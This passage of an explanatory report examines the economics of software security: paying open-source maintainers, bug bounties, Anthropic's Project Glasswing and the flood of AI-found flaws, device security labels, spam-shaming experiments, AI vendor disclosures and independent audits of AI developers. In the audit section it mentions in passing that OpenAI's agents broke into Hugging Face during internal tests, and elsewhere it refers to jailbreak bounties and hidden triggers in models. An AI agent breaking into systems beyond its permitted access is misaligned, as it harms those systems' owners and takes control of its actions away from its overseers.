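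Hugging Face could now ban pickle much more easily if the ban applied only to new repositories, since fewer than one in ten of the popular new ones contain it. The ban could start with the most downloaded models, much as PyPI began with its top 1% of projects, and exempt those that safetensors cannot represent. Older pickle files would remain available, so users would still need protection when loading them.

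## Paying open-source maintainers and bug finders

Package registries can require maintainers to do security work, but they rarely pay for it. Penalties wouldn't help much, because volunteers have no revenue to fine and can abandon the project if threatened, leaving users with software that nobody fixes.

A subsidy avoids this problem. For example, the supplier with 200 customers would buy its control if somebody paid it slightly more than the 290,000 a year it would otherwise lose.

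The Log4j flaw, reported in 2021, persuaded many people that someone should pay for open-source security. A small group of volunteers maintained Log4j, a free tool that programs use to record events. *Bug Bounties and FOSS* (Ellis and Bollampalli) recounts that the flaw entered the code in 2013 and nobody reported it for eight years, by which time Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had built Log4j into their software. Any of these companies could have paid for an audit, but most of the benefit would have gone to others.

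### Who pays maintainers, and for what

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency is the best-known public funder. By 2024 it had invested more than €23.5 million in over 60 open-source technologies. One award of more than €1 million went to KDE, which develops desktop software for Linux (Nestor, 2026, *KDE Receives Over €1M from Sovereign Tech Fund for Software Development*). A separate programme, described in the agency's *Sovereign Tech Resilience*, offers direct help with code, security audits, and bounties for finding and fixing flaws. The agency hires companies to do some of this work, so a project can get help even if its maintainers have no spare time. Neighbourhoodie, a former contractor that helped PHP and PyPI, reports in *NH:STA* (2026) that the latest contracts are designed to support projects over four years.

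Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project funded mainly by technology companies, concentrates on security. It has made more than 70 grants totalling over $20 million, according to Linux Foundation (2026). In 2024 its grants helped staff security teams at ten organisations, including the Python Software Foundation, as OpenSSF reports. In 2025 it spent $5.8 million on 14 projects, an average of about $414,000 each.

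GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund gives much smaller sums to more projects and ties them to security goals. Each project gets $10,000, of which $6,000 comes during a three-week training course and $2,000 at each of two security check-ins, after six and twelve months. The fourth group, covered in GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*, included LangChain, a popular library for building AI applications, and ONNX, a format for exchanging models. According to GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*, projects also receive $100,000 in credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The credits are worth ten times the cash, but maintainers can't use them as income.

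Companies also sponsor open-source foundations. Anthropic gave the Python Software Foundation $1.5 million, according to an announcement quoted by Willison (2026). The money supports the security of Python and PyPI as well as general work such as community grants.

A maintainer with general support may spend the time on features that users can see instead of on security. Payment for listed tasks gets those tasks done, and GitHub's later instalments give maintainers a reason to keep their safeguards in place. But $10,000 buys only 100 hours at $100 an hour, which isn't enough to maintain a neglected project. An audit is also of little use to a project that has nobody to act on its findings. Ellis and Bollampalli's first recommendation is to fund maintenance as a whole.

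### Whether payment makes projects safer

The most quoted evidence comes from Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers to meet listed security standards and sold businesses the assurance that those standards were met. In its 2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers, 60% were unpaid. Tidelift reported that paid maintainers were 55% more likely than unpaid ones to follow important security and maintenance practices.

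Tidelift had a commercial interest in this result, and respondents reported their own behaviour. Selection is a bigger problem, because money tends to go to large projects, which may have good practices anyway. Suppose that 60% of large projects and 20% of small ones sign their releases, whether or not anyone pays them. If half of paid maintainers but only 15% of unpaid maintainers run large projects, then 40% of paid maintainers and 26% of unpaid maintainers will sign releases. Paid maintainers would be 54% more likely to sign releases, even though payment had no effect.

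The funders' figures mostly measure activity. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) reports that the first three groups, 138 projects in all, received $1.38 million. They published 191 new CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known flaws) and dealt with more than 600 leaked passwords and keys. In the third group, 99% of projects finished with GitHub's core security features turned on. Removing a leaked key is a real improvement, but the figures cover only participants, who had volunteered for security training and might have done some of this work without it.

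GitHub could run a much better test by scoring applications and comparing projects that narrowly won a place with those that narrowly missed one. It could use outcomes anyone can check, such as whether projects pin their dependencies and how quickly they fix reported flaws. It could also choose at random among equally good applicants and let the others join a later group. Without such a comparison, the case for paying maintainers rests mostly on economic theory and the plausible idea that people with more time do more work.

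### Bug bounties as a price

A bug bounty is a payment to an outsider who finds a security flaw and reports it privately. It sets a price for flaws, so economists can ask how many more flaws people report when the price rises.

Raising bug bounties seems to bring in few extra reports. *Hacking for Good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) used data from the bounty platform HackerOne and estimated that a 10% higher reward brought in only 1% to 2% more valid reports. At the midpoint of that range, a company that pays $1,000 each for 100 reports would get about 111 if it doubled the reward. Its bill would rise from $100,000 to $222,000, so each extra report would cost about $11,000. The paper also found that programmes received fewer valid reports as they aged, probably because researchers find the easy flaws first.

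Google had better results when it raised rewards by up to 200% for the most serious flaws in July 2024. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) found that Google received more high-value reports after the change, from both experienced participants and skilled newcomers. The two findings are compatible, since serious reports can increase even if the total number of valid reports barely changes. Some of Google's gain may have been a loss for other companies, if the researchers would otherwise have examined those companies' software.

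AI has upset this market by making bad reports almost effortless to write. Suppose a report has a 2% chance of earning $500, which makes it worth $10 on average to the sender. Few people would spend an afternoon writing it for that, but it is worth sending if a chatbot can write it in a minute. If the maintainer needs an hour to check each report, they will spend an average of 50 hours checking for every genuine flaw they find.

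This happened to curl, a free tool for transferring data that billions of systems use. Fewer than 5% of the reports it received in 2025 were legitimate, and its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the bounty programme in early 2026. Bounty programmes had always attracted poor reports, but not on this scale. In older figures from the platform Bugcrowd, 18% of submissions to public programmes were valid, compared with 36% in invitation-only ones (eWEEK's *Vendors Finding Value in Bug Bounty Programs*). One remedy is therefore to restrict a programme to people with a good record. Another is to require a deposit, which is refunded unless the report is worthless. In the example above, a deposit of slightly more than $10 would make worthless reports unprofitable. Both measures also discourage honest newcomers.

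Ellis and Bollampalli argue that bounties can help mature projects by making it cheaper to search for flaws, but they recommend "Bounty Last, not First". A project that can't keep up with the flaws it already knows about gains little by paying people to find more. If a bounty rewards only the finder, the maintainer is left to fix the flaw unpaid. The German programme addresses this by rewarding fixes as well.

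### Bounties for AI software

The bounty platform huntr pays people who find flaws in GitHub projects once the project has patched them (Ayala, Ngo and Garcia, 2024, *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review*). Since 2023 it has concentrated on AI software. The platform lets researchers earn money by finding flaws in libraries whose maintainers could not afford a bounty.

AI laboratories pay for reports of flaws in their own systems. OpenAI raised its maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025. Two months later Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past a model's safety restrictions on many topics at once. A laboratory gains directly from these programmes but gains much less from paying for reports of flaws in a free library that its competitors also use, so outside funders have to pay for that work. Alpha-Omega, for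 example, paid for a security audit of vLLM, software that many companies use to run models on their servers (Alpha-Omega).

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had kept from the public because of its hacking ability, so that they could secure their software first. Partners in the programme, Project Glasswing, included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model usage credits and donated $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. In June it added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)).

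Organisations that employ their own developers made quick progress. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found using an older AI model on an earlier version.

Anthropic also scanned open-source projects itself. Its public dashboard (Anthropic (2026)) gives these totals for 2 November:

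| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from a security company that sells information about flaws, gives a lower rate by comparing the 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger with all 37,966 candidates. That comparison is too harsh because maintainers could not fix the roughly 33,000 candidates that Anthropic had not yet reported. The ledger also probably misses many fixes, since VulnCheck itself traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic. Many reports were recent too,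 as the ledger more than doubled in length between early September and November.

The security writer Bruce Schneier made two stronger criticisms in June: that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and that Anthropic had released too little detail for outsiders to judge its data (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details, since attackers could use them before a fix is available, but this leaves the public relying on its totals.

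The reports may also be less useful than the 94% confirmation rate suggests. Stenberg received 45 from Anthropic for curl. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, of the first 34 he examined, he judged 19 not to be vulnerabilities and six to be of low severity, while the other nine were still awaiting a verdict. One project can't establish an overall error rate, but Anthropic's rate covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, and it counts a real bug as a success even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer sees no reason to fix it.

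About 1,650 of the 7,349 entries in the ledger were duplicates, which reduce the programme's benefit because someone else had found those flaws anyway. But if defenders keep finding the same flaws independently, attackers with similar tools can probably find them too, so repairing them is more urgent. VulnCheck knew of attackers using only two of the 442 published flaws. This may mean most were unimportant, or that the repairs came in time.

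### Repairs are the bottleneck

More reports can reduce the number of repairs. Suppose a maintainer has 40 hours a month, and that checking a report takes two hours and repairing a flaw takes eight. The maintainer can check and repair four genuine reports a month, but if 20 arrive, checking them all leaves no time for repairs. Handling only the first four would still repair four flaws, but the maintainer might never reach the most dangerous one. If someone else checks the reports and writes the patches, and reviewing each patch takes four hours, the same maintainer can review ten a month.

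Maintainers told Anthropic much the same thing, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. By 29 October, the CVE catalogue of known flaws had gained 88,601 entries in 2026, up 125% on the same date a year earlier, according to Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*. Under the usual 90-day disclosure deadline, details of a flaw can become public before an overloaded volunteer has fixed it, in which case finding flaws faster helps attackers.

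Companies can avoid this because they control both finding and fixing the flaws. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, companies used its public model to patch over 2,100 flaws, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to businesses fixing their own code.

Several newer programmes try to reduce maintainers' work. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which staff reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Athena, a coalition of two dozen companies led by the security firm Chainguard, removes duplicates, groups reports and writes patches. By June it had produced more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to *New coalition aims to streamline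 open source bug fixes* (SC Media, 2026). Maintainers still have to review and accept a patch before ordinary users benefit, so this figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 629.

In August, Anthropic also announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers patch flaws (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026)). TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) objects that "credits are not maintainers", because they help only projects that already have people to use them. Credits can still help if the model writes patches good enough to review quickly. They cost Anthropic less than their face value because it is giving away its own product.

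### Who should pay

Companies that send maintainers large numbers of AI-generated reports are responsible for part of the work of checking them. If each report took two hours to check, the 3,225 that Anthropic sent without outside review would take maintainers 6,450 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed reports, and they may have good tools for sorting them. When maintainers haven't asked for unreviewed reports, the sender should check each one before sending it and, if possible, attach a patch.

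AI companies have begun to accept this. In March 2026 Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others gave $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, largely to help maintainers deal with AI-generated reports. OpenSSF (2026) acknowledges that grants alone won't solve the problem and plans to provide staff and tools as well.

Ordinary maintenance is harder to fund because every user benefits whether or not it contributes, as with the supplier's 200 customers. Voluntary funding therefore depends on a few users large enough to benefit even if they pay alone. They will fund the components they use most, so a library that thousands of small firms rely on may have no sponsor.

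A government can solve this by paying from compulsory taxes. The same problem reappears between countries, since German taxpayers are paying for software that the whole world uses. With an EU-wide fund, more of the benefit would go to those who pay. Research covered in Tech.eu's *Chronic underfunding of open source software poses strategic risk* (2025) proposes one modelled on the German agency, and OSI, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source, has asked the European Commission to create it. Such a fund would need to pay for people's time over several years, because a one-off audit identifies more flaws but doesn't provide anyone to fix them.

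## Security labels, ratings and supplier self-reports

Grants and taxes need someone willing to pay for other people's security. A label could get buyers to pay instead. The supplier with 200 customers could charge each of them enough to fund its security control if a trusted label showed them that the control was in place. Customers who ignored or distrusted the label would see only a higher price and might switch to a careless rival.

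*The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice* describes three kinds of label for internet-connected devices. A seal shows that a product meets a standard, an informational label lists its security practices, and a graded label rates its security with stars, letters or colours. A seal is the easiest to read, but it gives a supplier no reason to do more than the standard requires. An informational label rewards extra effort only if buyers understand the entries.

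A label that is easy to obtain can attract untrustworthy suppliers. Benjamin Edelman found in 2011 that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe checked little, and untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a seal.

### Experiments with labels on devices

Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues surveyed 1,371 Americans in January 2020 for *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers' Risk Perception*. Participants imagined buying a smart speaker or light bulb whose label gave one fact, such as whether it received automatic security updates. The labels generally changed how risky people thought the device was, but had less influence on whether they wanted to buy it. The researchers expect smaller effects in real shops, because participants spent no money and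 had nothing to distract them from the label.

The same team then tried to measure what people would pay, in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* They told participants that they could earn a discount coupon for a new device priced at $60. The method worked as follows:

1. Each participant saw a list of choices between two versions of the device. One choice might be a $35 coupon for a version without security updates or a $20 coupon for a version with automatic ones.
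2. The coupon for the better version shrank from row to row, from $35 down to $10.
3. The researchers promised to pick a row at random and honour the participant's choice in it, so participants had a reason to answer truthfully.
4. The row where a participant switched revealed the premium. Someone who accepted the $20 coupon for the better version but refused a $15 one valued the updates at between $15 and $20.

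The device did not exist. Afterwards the researchers explained this and paid everyone $10.

In the first phase, 130 people valued one improvement at a time. They would pay about $12 more for automatic security updates than for no updates. They considered a second login factor safer than a password but would not pay extra for it, mainly because it was inconvenient. Buyers may therefore not pay extra for a useful control even when they understand that it makes them safer.

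Another 50 people compared smart speakers with complete labels, each covering five practices.

| Comparison | Average premium |
|---|---|
| Best label over no information | $33.63 |
| Best label over worst label | $38.36 |
| No information over worst label | $22.83 |

The last row is a problem for voluntary labels, because a manufacturer with poor practices does better by disclosing nothing. Of the 50, 15 said they would assume that an unlabelled device was much like others on the market, although in theory buyers should treat a missing label as a bad sign. Emami-Naeini and colleagues therefore recommend compulsory labels. They cite estimates that labelling costs a manufacturer between $4,000 and $700,000. At a premium of $33.63, a manufacturer would recover the lower cost after 119 sales and the higher one after about 20,800, not counting the cost of better security.

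Real premiums are probably lower, because the speakers in the study were otherwise identical and the researchers analysed only people who had understood every term. In the first phase, 60% of people misunderstood "no access control", and nearly all of those thought it meant that the manufacturer could not control the device. The study also does not isolate a premium for security, since three of the five practices concerned privacy. Interest in security varies by product. *Security Update Labels* (2019) describes earlier research in which people thought security important when buying a home camera but not a smart toothbrush.

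Market data are consistent with the experiments but harder to interpret. *IoT Market Dynamics* (Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues, 2024) linked higher sales of smart devices to security and privacy information at the point of purchase. The study could not establish what caused the higher sales, and manufacturers that publish such information may also have better-known brands.

A company choosing an AI supplier has more at stake than a person buying a speaker, and it can have its own experts read the label. But it also has to answer harder questions, such as whether a developer has checked its training data for tampering.

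### Publishing the names of the worst spammers

A public ranking puts pressure on organisations that would never apply for a label. Spam is a good test of such rankings because hijacked computers send most of it, usually without their owners' knowledge, and nearly all the harm falls on other people. Researchers can also count the spam an organisation sends without its cooperation.

In *Improving Internet Security Through Information Disclosure*, Tang, Linden and colleagues (2013) studied 1,718 networks in eight countries. Between May and July 2011 they began publishing monthly lists of the ten networks that sent the most spam in the United States, Canada, Belgium and Turkey. They collected the same data for Indonesia, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Iran but kept it private. They estimated that by January 2012 the rankings had reduced spam from networks in the four countries with published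 lists by about 16%.

After a medical centre topped the list, its security chief reported that staff had found one user's account sending thousands of messages. Changing the password stopped them immediately. The problem had persisted through lack of attention rather than the cost of fixing it.

The 16% estimate is weak evidence, however. The researchers chose countries where they expected to attract publicity, and organisations there already sent about half as much spam on average as those in the comparison countries. Spam was also falling almost everywhere. It fell by 69% in the United States, but by 71% in the Netherlands, where the researchers published no rankings. In March 2011, just before the rankings began, Microsoft and others shut down Rustock, a huge network of hijacked computers, and the shutdown may have affected some countries more than others.

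The estimate also depends on the method. It was nearly six times as large before Tang and colleagues adjusted for earlier spam levels and network size. A version using logarithms, taken at face value, implies that spam fell by 94%. The rankings may well have reduced spam, but a comparison of four countries with four others cannot establish by how much.

### Private warnings and public ones

He, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Cybersecurity Policies Design and Evaluation*, ran a much stronger test. They assigned 7,919 American organisations at random to three equal groups in early 2014:

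- The control group received nothing.
- The private group received emails giving the organisation's spam volume, its rank within its industry and the addresses of the computers responsible.
- The public group received the same emails, which added that anyone could look up the results on a website.

In a randomised experiment, private warnings had no significant effect on spam, but warnings combined with publicity reduced it among organisations that sent a lot. Random assignment makes other explanations unlikely, though the result covers only large spammers, and private warnings may have had an effect too small to detect. Andrew Whinston, one of the researchers, wants the federal government to set up a body that monitors companies' security and names the worst performers, according to McCombs School of Business' *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*.

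An experiment in Asia gave similar results. In *Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness*, Zhuang, Choi and colleagues randomly chose 631 of 1,262 firms in 2017, emailed them about their security and published their results on a website. Spam fell significantly compared with the other 631 firms. The number of phishing sites on firms' servers did not fall overall, although there was weak evidence that it fell among firms that were not internet or web-hosting providers. Every treated firm faced both emails and publicity, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Judging by its summary figures, about four in ten of the emailed firms opened at least one email, and about one in seven visited the website.

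Private warnings seem to work better when a flaw endangers the system's owner. In 2014 the Heartbleed flaw let attackers read passwords and keys from the memory of web servers. Durumeric and colleagues (*The Matter of Heartbleed*, 2014) emailed the operators of a random half of the systems that were still vulnerable weeks after the flaw was disclosed. About 39.5% of the notified group soon repaired it, compared with 26.8% of the others, so most of those warned still did not act promptly. Spam mostly harms people outside the organisation it is sent from, which may explain why organisations needed the extra pressure of publicity to deal with it.

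Public rankings could work for AI suppliers where outsiders can measure failures. A researcher can, for example, search public code for a company's exposed credentials or check how long the company takes to repair known flaws, but nobody can rank suppliers by the number of hidden triggers in their models.

### The Singapore and American labels

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency launched its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for smart devices in October 2020. The label has four levels, and each includes the requirements of the levels below it.

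| Level | What the manufacturer must show | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic protections, such as unique default passwords and software updates | Manufacturer's declaration |
| 2 | Secure design and development | Manufacturer's declaration |
| 3 | No common known flaws in the software | Tests by an approved laboratory |
| 4 | Resistance to basic attacks | Trial attacks by an approved laboratory |

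The label shows buyers how much security the manufacturer claims, but they have to know that outside testing starts only at Level 3. The agency had labelled more than 200 products within about two years. The scheme is voluntary for most devices, but home Wi-Fi routers have had to reach at least Level 1 since 2021. Some of the uptake therefore results from a legal requirement and is weak evidence of demand from buyers. Nobody seems to have compared how often attackers take over labelled and unlabelled devices.

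Finland, Germany and South Korea have agreed to recognise Singapore's labels, and Singapore recognises theirs. It treats a device with the Finnish label as meeting Level 3 and one with the German label as meeting Level 2. These agreements make labels more valuable because a manufacturer can pay for one assessment and use it in several markets. They also give manufacturers a reason to apply wherever the checks are easiest, so each country depends on the others to keep their standards up.

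The American equivalent, the US Cyber Trust Mark, had a much harder start. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved the voluntary programme in March 2024. A device that passed tests at an accredited laboratory would carry a shield logo and a code that buyers could scan for details, such as how long the manufacturer would provide updates. In December 2024 the FCC chose UL Solutions, a product-testing company, to lead the programme, but then investigated the company's ties to China. UL Solutions withdrew in December 2025, before the mark reached shops.

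Federal purchasing could still help the mark. President Biden ordered that consumer devices sold to federal agencies carry it from January 2027, and President Trump kept that plan in June 2025. When UL withdrew as lead administrator, the FCC had about a year to replace it before the deadline. The mark cannot influence shoppers until it appears on products, and manufacturers had little reason to pay for tests while the programme's future was uncertain.

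### Scoring open-source projects

Free software has no packaging and no price, but users can still check a project before they adopt it. The Open Source Security Foundation's Scorecard does this automatically:

1. It runs about 18 checks on a project's public code repository. Examples are whether a second person reviews changes, whether the project pins its dependencies and whether it signs its releases.
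2. Each check gives a score from 0 to 10.
3. Each score receives a weight based on the seriousness of the risk: 10 for critical, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low.
4. The overall score is the weighted average of the checks that produced a result.

Suppose a project gets results on only three checks, scoring 4 for code review (high risk), 10 for pinned dependencies (medium) and 10 for having a licence (low). Its overall score is (4 × 7.5 + 10 × 5 + 10 × 2.5) ÷ 15, or 7. Averages can hide serious weaknesses. A project whose build process lets outsiders run code with access to its secrets would score 0 on the only critical check in the standard set, but it would still score about 9 out of 10 overall if it did perfectly on everything else. A user should therefore look at the individual checks, especially those that cover the release process.

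Higher security scores do not seem to predict fewer known vulnerabilities. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan et al., 2023) analysed packages from npm and PyPI. Packages with higher overall scores had more reported vulnerabilities, and models based on the individual checks explained only 9% to 12% of the variation in reported vulnerabilities between packages. The most informative checks were code review, active maintenance, protection of the main code branch and a published security policy.

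Projects with good security practices may have more reported flaws without being less safe. Well-run projects tend to be popular, so more researchers examine them, and a project with a clear way to report flaws will receive more reports. Judging projects by their number of reported flaws therefore penalises those that are best at finding them. Better tests would measure how quickly projects fix flaws, or whether attackers take over low-scoring projects more often than similar high-scoring ones.

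Scorecard's main advantage is that it relies on evidence anyone can check rather than on the maintainer's word. However, it uses only public information, and projects can easily pass some checks without improving their security, for example by adding a security policy that nobody follows. Because it examines code repositories, it also cannot detect tampering with a model's weights or training data.

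### What AI vendors disclose to public buyers

American cities and counties often have to rely on what AI vendors write about themselves. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, asks vendors to complete a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions about a system's design, data, performance and oversight. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine vendors and ten public officials. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 for how much useful information they contained.

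Vendors were best at describing what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 received the top score for this. Twenty-two disclosed little or nothing useful about their training data. One wrote that the data was "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one reported no performance results, and no vendor received the top score for evaluation. Those that gave a figure usually did not describe the test behind it. For example, one claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing".

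The vendors were vague for understandable reasons. The coalition publishes many of the sheets, and vendors feared that competitors would copy their methods. Many had also built their products on another company's model and did not know what data had gone into it. A supplier can only report what it has learned from its own suppliers, so gaps near the start of the supply chain reappear in every product further down.

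Vendors mostly wanted publicity in return for completing the FactSheet, and the coalition's searchable register provides some publicity. Several also asked for ready-made answers about widely used models, which would save work and make the sheets more consistent. The interviewers asked about badges, preferred listings and faster contracts, but the published findings do not include how much vendors valued these incentives.

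The interviewers described an idea to score each FactSheet and give better badges for higher scores. Such badges could easily reward vendors for writing fuller answers, whether or not their products improved, and the coalition's reviewers mainly check that the answers are complete. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to base a quality certificate on FactSheets alone. They find the sheets more useful for starting a conversation in which an official can ask what a vague answer means.

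The sample probably makes vendors look better than they are on average, because companies that join such a coalition are more willing than most to disclose information. But they might answer more frankly in confidence. The FactSheet also carries much less legal risk than the federal attestation form, whose signatories could be prosecuted for a wilfully false statement. A vendor's claim of "high accuracy" is so vague that it would be almost impossible to prove false.

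### Ratings of AI companies

Several groups publish ratings of the leading AI companies, but these ratings provide little information about security. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, asks a panel of experts to grade companies. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+. The panel graded six areas, including risk assessment and information sharing, but did not grade security separately.

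The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers changed the questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A company that frankly describes weak protections can score higher than a well-protected company that publishes little.

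Raters depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. Companies have good reason not to publish the details that matter most for security, such as who can copy a model's weights, because attackers could use them. Ratings may still encourage companies to publish policies that outsiders can hold them to. Customers who want to know whether a company follows its policies need someone to inspect its internal practices.

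### Outside audits and who pays for them

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts audit leading AI developers with access to confidential information. The auditors would verify each company's claims and assess its practices against outside standards. They would examine the whole organisation, including its information security and the models it uses internally. Unlike a review of public products, such an audit would have covered the internal tests in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

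The proposal defines four levels of assurance. Level 1 corresponds to current best practice and relies heavily on information from the company. At Level 2, which the proposal recommends as a near-term goal for leading companies, auditors see more confidential material and take less on trust. At Level 4, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also want conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change, because an update to an AI system can make an audit misleading within days. Yearly certificates, such as Cyber Essentials, do not expire early when the facts change.

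Audits cost more than self-reports and require companies to share secrets, so auditing every small supplier would be wasteful. It may work better to have every supplier report on itself and have auditors check one in ten at random each year. The supplier with 200 customers saves 290,000 a year by skipping its control, so under this scheme it would gain by lying unless getting caught cost it more than 2.9 million. Losing several large customers might be enough to deter it. The threat would be weaker for a small supplier that could close down and start again under another name.

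Outside auditors also have a conflict of interest when the company they audit chooses and pays them. An auditor that reports too many problems may lose the client to a more lenient rival. LiteLLM's certificates, which it obtained with help from Delve, raised similar doubts.

The best evidence on this conflict comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the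 plants then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show that payment alone caused the improvement. Remeasuring smoke from a chimney is also much easier than repeating a judgement about a company's security. Still, the plants became cleaner and the reports more accurate, a kind of result that studies of labels and ratings seldom provide.

Brundage and colleagues suggest several protections for AI audits. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before taking a job at a company they had audited. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, which gives them relevant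 experience but also an interest in demand for audits.

The Gujarat method would be harder to apply to the leading AI developers. There are few of them and few auditors with the necessary expertise, so random assignment would repeatedly pair the same firms, and each developer would provide a large part of an auditor's income. An insurer or a large customer could hire the auditor instead, since either would lose money if the auditor overlooked a serious weakness.
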